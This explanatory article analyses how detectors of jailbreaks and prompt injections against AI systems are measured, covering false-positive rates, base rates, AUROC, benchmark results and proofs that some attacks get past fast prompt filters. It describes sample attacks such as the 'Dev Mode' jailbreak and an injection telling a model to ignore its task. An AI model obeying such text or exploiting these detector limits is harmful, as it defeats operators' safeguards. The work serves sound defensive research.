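# Zero False-Positive Rates in Adversarial-Attack Detection: What They Require and Whether Detection Extends to Unfamiliar Attacks

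## Attack detectors, their errors, and the effect of rare attacks

An attack detector is a program that scores an AI system's inputs, or its exchanges with users, for signs of attack and flags those that score above a threshold. Companies that run large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use detectors as a protection separate from the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Other detectors protect image classifiers.

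A detector can miss an attack, or it can flag a harmless input, which is called a false positive or false alarm. Some detectors have had a false-positive rate of zero in tests. That rate depends only on harmless inputs, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector catches, whether familiar or new.

### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker can shift the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small for a person to notice, choosing the shifts so that an image classifier labels the picture "toaster".

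A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developer has told it to refuse. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits jailbreaks into an exploit, the wording that gets around the model's training, and a payload, the request itself. Its example is "Dev Mode v2", the most popular entry on a jailbreak-sharing website on one day in June 2023. The prompt tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and act as a version of ChatGPT with "Developer Mode" switched on. It ends with a blank slot for the user's question, which can be harmless, such as a request for a lentil soup recipe.

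A prompt injection is an instruction placed in the text a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program asked to summarise the Declaration of Independence. Someone has added an instruction at the end of the text to ignore the original task and output "Injected", and the program does so. The same attack on an email assistant could make it send spam.

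Injections and jailbreaks overlap in wording but differ in their target. An injection subverts an application's task and need not ask for anything harmful, whereas a jailbreak tries to get around the developer's refusals and needs no application or third party. Jacob and colleagues conclude that an injection detector should flag almost no ordinary chat, because people who type directly into a chatbot have little reason to attack themselves.

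### From score to action

Most detectors read the input. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a gateway that receives one string of text and blocks or forwards it, without seeing the model's reply or any earlier request. Other detectors read the output. Llama Guard 4 is a safety classifier that can do either, and NVIDIA's card for it explains the tradeoff. Filtering the input stops unsafe content before the model responds, while filtering the output first gives the model a chance to handle the prompt properly. A detector can also read the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. *PIShield* (2025) does this to find prompt injections. It needs only a single pass of the text through the model and no generated reply, but the operator must have access to the model's internals, which rules out most models that a company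 rents from someone else.

Whatever the detector reads, it normally produces a numerical score. In the documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small free detector of jailbreaks and injections, the text "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a prompt that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and explain some unsafe action scores 1.000. Any sensible threshold separates those two. Inputs that score in between are harder to classify, and the verdict on them depends on where the operator has set the threshold.

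When a detector flags an input, the simplest response is to block it. Shire and Kim point out that a block at the gateway is final, because the input never reaches the model. Some operators instead send the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 5, which has less biological capability, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting to GPT-5.2 for requests that look like cyberattacks. Operators can also escalate. For example, OpenAI runs additional, slower checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests, and past certain thresholds it may limit a customer's access while it reviews the activity.

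The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. For Opus 5 users who have turned off automatic switching, a false alarm is an annoyance. It pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message and try again, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The effect was worse for the independent testers in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, who could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to an older model.

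Operators sometimes accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. Anthropic judged a missed attack to be worse than a false alarm. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it says that it deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably benign, as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

### The rates, from one table of counts

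Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 harmless inputs and 100 attacks and sorts them by score. (The numbers are invented.)

| Score | Harmless inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 1 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9 | 30 |
| Below 0.5 | 990 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless inputs and 90 of the 100 attacks. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 1%. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of attacks that it flags, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The flag rate is the share of all inputs that the detector flags, 100 out of 1,100, or 9.1%.

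The FPR and the detection rate each use only one column of the table, so they do not depend on the proportion of attacks in the test set. Precision and the flag rate use both columns, so they change with that proportion. The flag rate is the only one of the four that an operator can measure on live traffic without knowing which inputs were attacks, so it is easy to mistake for an FPR. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the FPR cannot be much higher than the flag rate, because false alarms are a subset of flags. But a detector that misses every attack can also have a low flag rate.

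Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the FPR to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%. Plotting the detection rate (vertical axis) against the FPR (horizontal axis) for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Every curve runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A detector that flags inputs by coin toss sits at the midpoint of the diagonal between those corners, because it flags half the attacks and half of all other inputs.

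A detector that never fires has a false-positive rate of exactly zero, but it also detects no attacks. A claim of a zero false-positive rate is therefore informative only if it comes with the detection rate at the same threshold.

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, boils the curve down to one number. It equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, with ties counted as half. The table holds 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs. If inputs in the same row count as tied, the attacks win

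60 × 999.5 + 30 × 994.5 + 10 × 495 = 94,755

of them, for an AUROC of about 0.948.

That figure does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to running one. The area covers false-positive rates (FPRs) from 0 to 100%, and an operator who can tolerate 1% uses only the leftmost hundredth of it. Detectors with similar areas can therefore perform very differently at a low FPR. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the first Prompt Guard had an area of 0.987 on Meta's private English test but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% FPR. Its successor had an area of 0.998 and caught 97.5% at the same FPR.

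### Why operators want rates near zero

Precision was 90% in the table because one input in eleven was an attack. Attacks are usually much rarer in live traffic. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the same detector still has a 90% detection rate and a 1% FPR. Among a million inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged inputs are attacks, so precision falls from 90% to 0.9%.

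In symbols, if *a* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the FPR,

precision = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

| FPR | False alarms per million inputs | Attacks flagged | Share of flags that are attacks | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% | 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% | 0.019% |

For half of all flags to be real, the FPR must be about equal to the detection rate times the share of attacks, which is 0.009% here. The table's figures are also optimistic because they hold detection at 90% as the FPR falls, while a stricter threshold normally lowers the detection rate. If the detector caught only 60% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, as in the invented test, 5.7% of flags would be real instead of 8%.

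Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is how common the thing being looked for is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the idea to computer security. It starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

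He then imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. He groups the records in tens to make 100,000 events, and two of these events are intrusions. If the system detects every intrusion and has an FPR of one in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% reduces that share to 58%, whereas keeping perfect detection but raising the FPR to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise intrusions.

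Axelsson assumes that one security officer, who has other duties, reads the network's alarms, and argues that most people would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. He had no computer-security experiments to support this, so he drew on studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships. He acknowledges that his attack frequencies are also assumptions. Even so, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, held that the base-rate fallacy was still in effect and that the field had no clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be.

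The base rate for language models is just as poorly known, but Piet and colleagues provide one estimate. They found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or about one in 365. They manually checked only prompts that had drawn a toxic reply from a test model, so the true number may be higher. This base rate is far more favorable to a detector than one attack in 10,000, but a detector with 90% detection and a 1% FPR, the rate many evaluations use, would still be right in only about 20% of its flags. With a 0.1% FPR, it would be right in about 71%.

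When a detector acts automatically, nobody reads the alarms, so precision matters less and the number of false alarms matters more. A 1% FPR disrupts about 10,000 of every million harmless requests, even when there are no attacks. Jacob et al. and Piet et al. therefore both report detection at an FPR of 0.1%.

When attacks are rare, overall accuracy also makes detectors look better than they are. In the example with one attack in 10,000, the detector that never flags anything is correct on 99.99% of inputs, while the working detector, with its 9,999 false alarms, is correct on about 99%.

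### What a rate counts, and how false alarms add up

A false-positive rate (FPR) depends on the unit used to calculate it. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and acknowledged avoiding it by fixing his unit at ten log records. For a chatbot, the unit might be a prompt, an exchange (a prompt with its reply) or a whole session. If 1,000 harmless sessions of 20 exchanges each produce 20 false alarms, each in a different session, the FPR is 0.1% per exchange and 2% per session, and a product page could accurately report either figure.

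False alarms also accumulate within a single long document. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. A 5,000-token document therefore needs ten checks. If each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the document has a 9.6% chance of at least one.

The effect is strongest for agents, systems in which a language model works through a task in many steps and reads web pages, files and the results of other programs on the way. If the detector checks every one of those texts and a task involves 50 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm on an entirely harmless task is

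1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

If a detector has an FPR of 0.1% per check, a benign task with 50 independent checks has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance under 1%, each check needs an FPR of about 0.02%.

Real texts are likely to violate the assumption that the checks are independent. An agent that spends its task reading one website sees similar wording repeatedly, so its false alarms tend to occur together. The chance of a false alarm during a task would be only 1% if all 50 checks always gave the same result, and 50% if no two false alarms ever occurred in the same task. Clustering lowers the share of tasks that a false alarm interrupts, but it can also mean that certain users, such as people researching security, encounter one in nearly every task.

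### "Harmless" is a labelling decision

Calculating any of these rates requires first sorting the test inputs into attacks and harmless inputs. This takes judgment when an input has features of both, as with the lentil soup request inside the Dev Mode template, where the request is harmless but the template is a known attack. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) uses one scale for how harmful a request is and another for whether it comes directly or as a jailbreak. The soup request is at the bottom of the harm scale and at the top of the jailbreak scale.

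Meta's definition for Prompt Guard 2 counts a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, even if it could do no harm, so a flag on the soup request is a correct detection. In other tests, such as the one in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the same flag is a false positive because the label depends on the intent of the request.

Other boundaries between attacks and benign inputs are also a matter of choice. Jacob and colleagues call any input without a prompt injection benign, even if it is toxic or breaks a provider's rules, because their detector is built for a different task. Piet and colleagues accept either label for jailbreak attempts that fail. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier flags content outside the scope Anthropic set for it, so changing the scope changes the count. Each choice suits a particular purpose. An operator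 who wants early warning of people trying out exploits has good reason to flag the template whatever it contains, while one who mainly wants to avoid turning customers away has good reason not to.

Labelling inputs by form instead of intent can be enough to reduce the FPR to zero. In the invented test, the detector flagged 10 of 1,000 harmless inputs at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose that all ten were innocent questions in jailbreak templates and that the test contained no others like them. Under labelling by intent, they are false positives and the FPR is 1%. Under labelling by form, they count as attacks, so the detector has caught 100 of 110 attacks, a detection rate of 90.9%, and flagged none of the 990 remaining harmless inputs.

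## The detection rate left when the threshold allows no false positives

Any detector can reach a false-positive rate (FPR) of zero on a test if its operator raises the threshold far enough, but it then misses more attacks. In the invented test of 1,000 harmless inputs and 100 attacks, a threshold of 0.9 caught 60 attacks and left one false alarm. Suppose that the harmless input behind that false alarm scores 0.97, and that 35 attacks score higher. The detector flags only inputs that score above the threshold, so raising the threshold to 0.97 removes the false alarm but also misses another 25 attacks, which leaves a detection rate of 35%. Raising it further could only miss more attacks.

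The same holds for any test. The lowest threshold with no false positives is the highest harmless score, so the detection rate that remains is the share of attacks that score above every harmless input. If *M* is the highest harmless score,

detection rate at zero FPR = (number of attacks that score above *M*) / (number of attacks).

The result therefore depends heavily on one input. Without the harmless input at 0.97, the highest harmless score would be below 0.9, and the same detector would catch at least 60% of attacks with no false alarms. Adding harmless inputs to a test can raise *M* but cannot lower it, so the detection rate at zero false positives for a given set of attacks can only fall or stay the same.

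A detector can catch every attack with no false positives only if every attack scores higher than every harmless input. Any threshold between the highest harmless score and the lowest attack score then works, and the AUROC is exactly 1.

### The best trade between false alarms and missed attacks

Scores can overlap because the detector is poor, or because attackers and ordinary users send the same kinds of text. The Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933) identifies the rule that catches the most attacks for a given FPR. The rule flags the inputs whose frequency among attacks is highest relative to their frequency in harmless traffic.

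As an example, suppose that all the email an assistant reads falls into four kinds. (The numbers are invented.)

| Kind of email | Share of harmless email | Share of attacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader to ignore earlier instructions | 0.01% | 40% | 4,000 |
| Contains hidden text | 0.09% | 30% | 333 |
| Mentions an AI assistant | 1.9% | 20% | 10.5 |
| None of these | 98% | 10% | 0.1 |

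An operator who can accept an FPR of 0.1% should flag the first two kinds of email, which reaches that limit and catches 70% of attacks. With the same limit, flagging emails that mention an AI assistant instead would catch about 1%. With a limit of 0.01%, the operator should flag only the first kind, which catches 40%. With a limit of zero, the operator can't flag anything, because every kind of email on the list sometimes comes from a harmless sender.

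In symbols, let *p*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in harmless traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability among attacks. The likelihood ratio is

*L*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*).

The best rule flags *x* when *L*(*x*) > *k*, with *k* chosen to give the FPR that the operator wants. (If many inputs have a ratio of exactly *k*, the rule may have to flag a random fraction of them.)

The proof compares the best rule with any other rule whose FPR is the same or lower. The inputs that only the other rule flags each have a ratio of at most *k*, while those that only the best rule flags each have a ratio of at least *k*. The first group makes up no more of the harmless traffic than the second, and its ratios are no higher, so it can't contain more of the attacks.

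At an FPR of exactly zero, the rule can flag only inputs with *p*(*x*) = 0, which harmless users never send. The detection rate therefore cannot exceed the share of attacks made up of such inputs. This is the simplest of several bounds that hold for every detector.

Nobody knows *p* and *q* for real text, so developers train classifiers to approximate the ratio. The classifier's scores only need to rank texts in the same order as *L*, since any score that always rises with *L* gives the same ROC curve. The ratio depends on which attacks are in circulation, so the best detector for one year's attacks may not be the best for the next year's.

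### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that attack scores follow another of the same width with a mean of δ. The AUROC is then

AUROC = Φ(δ / √2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score alone. An AUROC of 0.95 requires δ / √2 = 1.645, so δ = 2.33. The two means are 2.33 standard deviations apart.

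For an FPR of *f*, the threshold *t* must satisfy 1 − Φ(*t*) = *f*, and the detection rate is Φ(δ − *t*). An FPR of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33, which is also the mean of the attack scores, δ, so the detector catches half of the attacks.

| FPR | Threshold | Detection rate, AUROC 0.95 | Detection rate, AUROC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 22% | 58% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 8% | 33% |
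| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.8% | 7% |

No other rule applied to the same scores would catch more attacks at the same FPR. The likelihood ratio at score *s* is e^(δ*s* − δ²/2), which rises with *s*, so a simple threshold is optimal by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. To catch 90% of attacks, the detector would need an AUROC of about 0.995 at an FPR of 1% and about 0.9998 at an FPR of 0.01%.

A normal distribution has no upper end, so no threshold makes the true FPR zero. A finite test can still show no false positives, but the detection rate at that threshold depends on how many harmless inputs the test includes. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, the rate would typically be about 45% with 100 harmless inputs, about 19% with 1,000, and about 0.6% with a million.

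Real detection rates can be higher than this curve if many attacks contain something that harmless text almost never has, such as a well-known jailbreak template. Those attacks score far above everything else, so the detector still catches them at very strict thresholds. Rates can also be lower than the curve if a few harmless inputs score extremely high, which could easily happen when someone pastes a jailbreak into a chat to ask how it works.

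The detection rate at a low FPR also depends on where the attacks' scores fall relative to the threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that compares a model's activations on a prompt with its activations on reference prompts. One of their attack families consists of 500 jailbreaks that make the same request with different suffixes. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for this family. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts formed two equally wide bell curves, that AUROC would give a detection rate of about 73% at an FPR of 5.4%, but MTK caught only 11.4% of the attacks. Most of the attacks scored just under the threshold, and MTK caught all 500 when the threshold was lowered to give an FPR of 7.6%.

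### Scores that pile up at the maximum

Many detectors convert their raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1, which squeezes high scores together. With the usual logistic conversion and 32-bit numbers, every raw score above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so raw scores of 18 and 30 become equal. Suppose that 0.3% of harmless inputs and most of the attacks score exactly 1. A threshold just below 1 flags all of them, for an FPR of at least 0.3%, while a threshold at 1 flags nothing, and no setting exists between the two.

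Jacob and colleagues tested several detectors of prompt injections. At its default threshold of 0.5, Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 2.91% of their harmless inputs and 22.8% of the injections. Raising the threshold to 0.999 still left an FPR of 1.80%. The FPR fell to about 1% only at a threshold of 0.99988, where the detection rate was 12.8%. Three other detectors had no usable threshold for an FPR of 0.05%, because they reached it only at a threshold of 1.0.

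Keeping the raw scores separates inputs that tie only because of rounding. It doesn't help if the harmless inputs also have higher raw scores than the attacks.

### PromptShield at its strictest settings

PromptShield is both a benchmark and a detector that Jacob and colleagues trained on part of that benchmark. They trained the detector on about 20,000 examples, roughly half of them injections, and tested it on about 24,000 items from separate datasets. The harmless test items included real chatbot conversations, writing tasks and programming problems. Most rows below give results for other developers' detectors on the same test.

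| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | no threshold |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
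| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | no threshold |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | 3.4% | no threshold | no threshold |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the larger PromptShield detector caught about seven times as many injections as its best competitor, but at 0.05% it missed more than half of them. Two Gaussian score distributions with an AUROC of 0.998 would still give detection rates of about 84% at 0.1% and 78% at 0.05%, so PromptShield's detection rate falls much faster than the Gaussian example suggests. InjecGuard exceeded the detection rates its AUROC would imply under the same Gaussian assumption, which are about 10% at an FPR of 1% and 2% at 0.1%.

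The figures for the lowest FPR depend on very few inputs. In a test of 24,000 items, an FPR of 0.05% means at most 12 false alarms. Jacob and colleagues found that the random split between training and validation data affected the results at extremely low FPRs, though their detector still outperformed the others.

They also set every detector's threshold on the test data, and wrote that they should have used the validation data instead. This makes all the detectors look better than they would in use, because an operator can't set a threshold on future traffic. The benchmark probably favors PromptShield in particular, because two of the three sources of test injections use the same four templates as its training data, although with different linking phrases such as "Oh, never mind". PromptShield's larger size also helps it. Its 184-million-parameter version, built on the same base model as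 InjecGuard and ProtectAI, had about twice InjecGuard's detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, a much smaller lead than the larger version's.

More training data did not improve detection at an FPR of 0.05%, the strictest setting. Increasing the training set from 5,000 examples to 20,000 raised detection at an FPR of 1% from 89.6% to 94.8%, but detection at 0.05% went from 50.7% to 47.5%. Jacob and colleagues did improve it by training a version of the detector without chatbot conversations. With the threshold set for an FPR of 0.05% on text from applications, such as summarising tools, this version caught 70.9% of injections, compared with 53.7% for the version also trained on conversations. However, its FPR on real conversations was 0.32% instead of 0.06%. A developer who screens a single application could reasonably choose the narrower version, but a company that also screens a public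 chatbot would have about five times as many false alarms on the chatbot's conversations.

### Prompt Guard 2 in Meta's tests and a later one

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) presented Prompt Guard 2 in *LlamaFirewall* as part of a set of protections for AI agents that Meta uses in production. At an FPR of 1% on Meta's private English test, the larger version (86M) caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one (22M) caught 88.7%. The researchers built the test from datasets not used in training, but did not report the number of prompts or run competing detectors on it.

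Prompt Guard 1 was an extreme case of good ranking and poor detection. On the bell curves, its AUROC of 0.987 would imply a detection rate of about 79%, but the actual rate was 21.2%. Meta credits the improvement to a training change that reliably gives the highest scores to prompts similar to known attacks. Chennabasappa and colleagues also narrowed the detector's target to explicit attempts to override instructions. Prompt Guard 1 was meant to flag any text that might redirect a model, which caused too many false alarms when the detector had no information about what the user wanted.

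For agents, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel, in which an agent's tools can return text containing injections. They set each detector's threshold at the point where false alarms reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by 3%, then measured how many attacks the detector prevented. According to Meta's model card, the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks, the smaller one 78.4% and Prompt Guard 1 67.6%. The three competing detectors prevented between 12.9% and 22.2%.

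In a second AgentDojo test, Chennabasappa and colleagues reported attack success directly. They replayed recorded runs of ten language models, which had each done all the tasks once normally and once under attack. If the detector flagged a run, a successful normal run counted as a failure and a successful attack counted as prevented. The larger Prompt Guard 2 cut attack success from 17.6% to 7.5%, while utility fell from 47.7% to 47.0%, a loss of about 7 of the 970 normal runs. All the attacks used a single template, and the researchers warned that Prompt Guard alone might not be enough against more varied ones.

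Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, retested Prompt Guard 2 and several of PromptShield's competitors, but not PromptShield itself. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, which guaranteed that the outputs were harmless, and then planted injections in those outputs. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and the third, BIPIA, places attacks in emails, tables and programming answers. The table gives detection rates at an FPR of 1%.

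| Detector | AgentDojo (585 harmless, 432 attacks) | τ-bench (1,533 harmless, 584 attacks) | BIPIA (1,200 harmless, 2,435 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| InjecGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

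Prompt Guard 2 did much worse on all three benchmarks than on Meta's private test, where it scored 97.5%, even though Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless inputs used for the test, which favors the detectors. InjecGuard's training data included BIPIA inputs, which explains its 95.1% on that benchmark. Horizon-Labs, a detector from 2026, did best on both agent benchmarks.

In Liu's results, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench at its default threshold. With a looser threshold that allowed an FPR of 1% on the same outputs, it caught 60.8% of the attacks, so it must have missed at least 39.2% at the default threshold.

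### Why AUROC and F1 hide the strict end

AUROC averages the detection rate over every FPR, so the range below 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to it, and a detector that fails completely in that range can still have a high AUROC. Suppose one harmless input out of 1,000 scores higher than all 100 attacks, and every other harmless input scores lower than all of them. Of the 100,000 pairs of an attack and a harmless input, 100 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.999, but the detection rate with no false positives is zero.

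A detector with a much lower AUROC can catch more attacks at zero false positives. If half of the attacks score above every harmless input and the other half are mixed evenly among the harmless inputs, the AUROC is only 0.75, but the detector catches 50% of attacks with no false positives.

The PromptShield results show that AUROC is unreliable for choosing a detector. Among the competitors, Prompt Guard 1 had the best AUROC by a wide margin, yet InjecGuard caught more injections at an FPR of 1%. Prompt Guard 1 led at 0.1% and InjecGuard led again at 0.05%, so the ranking also depends on which low FPR is used. Tehabsim and colleagues saw a similar gap in detectors that read a model's internals. Average AUROCs were as high as 0.962, but none of the detectors averaged above 41.6% detection at an FPR of 1%.

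One alternative is partial AUROC, which averages over low FPRs only. Shire and Kim compared two detectors on FPRs below 10%, and the one that did worse overall had the higher partial AUROC, 0.937 to 0.850. Even choosing the threshold in hindsight, they could not get the other detector's FPR down to 5% on 1,472 difficult harmless prompts while still catching half of the attacks. The lowest FPR they reached was 15.5%. But partial AUROC's 10% cutoff is still high for an operator who needs an FPR of 0.1%.

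F1 has a different problem. It combines precision and the detection rate at one threshold, often the default of 0.5:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

F1 depends on how common attacks are, because precision does. In the invented test, F1 is 0.90 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.75 at 0.9, which makes the lower threshold look better. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the same detector with the same scores has an F1 of 0.018 at 0.5 and 0.10 at 0.9, so the higher threshold is now better.

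AUROC is still useful in small tests because it draws on every pair of inputs, which makes it steadier than a detection rate that depends on a few high-scoring harmless inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues would keep it as a secondary measure. For the main results, they recommend the detection rate for each attack family at a stated low FPR, and the FPR that the same threshold actually produces on traffic like the operator's own.

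A claim of zero false positives needs to come with the detection rate at the same threshold, the number of harmless inputs in the test, and an explanation of how the tester chose the threshold. Detection rates with one, two and five false alarms allowed would also help. In the invented test, allowing one false alarm raises detection from 35% to at least 60%, which readers couldn't learn from the zero false-positive result alone.

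## Mathematical limits on separating attacks from harmless inputs

If attackers and ordinary users sometimes send identical inputs, no detector that sees only the inputs can separate every attack from every harmless input. The total variation distance (TV) between attacks and harmless inputs measures how little the two overlap, and it limits how well any detector can separate them, however much data or computing power its developer has.

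### The bound on every detector

For any set of inputs, take the share of attacks that fall in the set and subtract the share of harmless inputs that do. TV is the largest difference that any set gives. It is 0 if attacks and harmless inputs have the same distribution, and 1 if they have nothing in common. For every detector,

detection rate − FPR ≤ TV.

To prove this, let *A* be the set of inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of attacks in *A*, and the FPR is the share of harmless inputs in *A*. TV is the largest difference between those two shares for any set, so the difference for *A* can't exceed it. (A detector that flags some inputs at random averages over several sets, and an average can't exceed the largest value either.)

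In the earlier example with four kinds of email, the first three kinds form the set with the largest difference. They make up 90% of attacks and 2% of harmless email, so TV is 0.88. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022), which applies the same bound to privacy attacks, explains how to read TV from a plot. A line parallel to the diagonal that just touches the best possible ROC curve from above meets the vertical axis at TV.

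At an FPR of exactly zero, the stricter limit from the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies, and the detector can catch only attacks that harmless users never send. An example with two outcomes shows how much this matters. Suppose that a detector sees only whether an email contains hidden text, and that two companies use it. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless emails with hidden text | 0% | 1% |
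| Attacks with hidden text | 59% | 60% |
| TV | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AUROC | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Highest detection rate at zero FPR | 59% | 0% |

Company A can flag every email with hidden text without raising a false alarm. Company B can catch 60% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, but to reach zero it has to stop flagging hidden text, and then it has nothing to flag. Both companies have the same total variation distance and AUROC.

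PromptShield's results have the same pattern. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a limit on AUROC from the total variation distance:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The larger PromptShield detector had an AUROC of 0.998, so the TV between its scores for injections and for harmless inputs must have been at least 0.937. A TV that high does not rule out detecting more than 93% of injections with no false alarms, but the detector caught only 47.5% at an FPR of 0.05%. A few high-scoring harmless inputs can greatly reduce detection at such a low FPR while barely changing TV or AUROC.

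### What the bound leaves possible

In practice, an operator can settle for a detector that almost never flags harmless inputs. If harmless users send a certain string once in a trillion requests, a detector that flags it has an FPR above zero, but an operator with a billion requests has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a false alarm. A detector for a narrow class of attacks, such as those that contain one long string of random-looking characters, can therefore have an FPR too low to measure, although it will miss attacks without the string.

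The limit also depends on what information the detector receives. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies the bound to monitors of AI agents, which usually receive only selected variables and records of what the agent did. If failing and healthy runs look identical in that data, no monitor restricted to it can separate them. More information can increase the distance between the two. For example, "Please send the invoice to this new address" could be a routine email from a colleague or an injection from a stranger. The text is identical, but a detector that also receives the sender's identity may be able to tell them apart.

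Another way to increase the distance is to judge many inputs together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if single texts from two sources have a TV of δ, then *n* independent texts from the same source have a TV of at least

1 − 2e^(−*n*δ²/2).

With δ = 0.1, a detector that judges one text can have a detection rate at most 10 percentage points above its FPR. If it judges 1,000 texts together, TV is at least 0.987, and the detector can keep both its FPR and its miss rate below 0.7%. An operator could do this with all the requests from one account. But the calculation assumes that an attacker's requests are all attacks, and a real attacker can mix one attack with hundreds of ordinary questions or spread attacks over many accounts. The true FPR also stays above zero if harmless users occasionally send every kind of request that attackers do.

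The bound assumes that the distributions of attacks and harmless inputs are fixed, but an attacker can choose what to send and can lower the total variation distance (TV) by imitating harmless traffic, as long as the attack still works. The bound also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the best detector, or establish whether a developer can learn one from harmless examples alone.

### Filters much faster than the model

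Attacks can also differ from harmless inputs in ways that take a filter too long to find. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, such attacks can get past every prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects.

The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. Rivest and colleagues proposed these in 1996 as a way to send a message "to the future". Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a long series of steps that extra processors can't shorten. Nobody has proved that the puzzle Rivest and colleagues proposed has this property, though Ball and colleagues cite decades of experience as evidence that it does.

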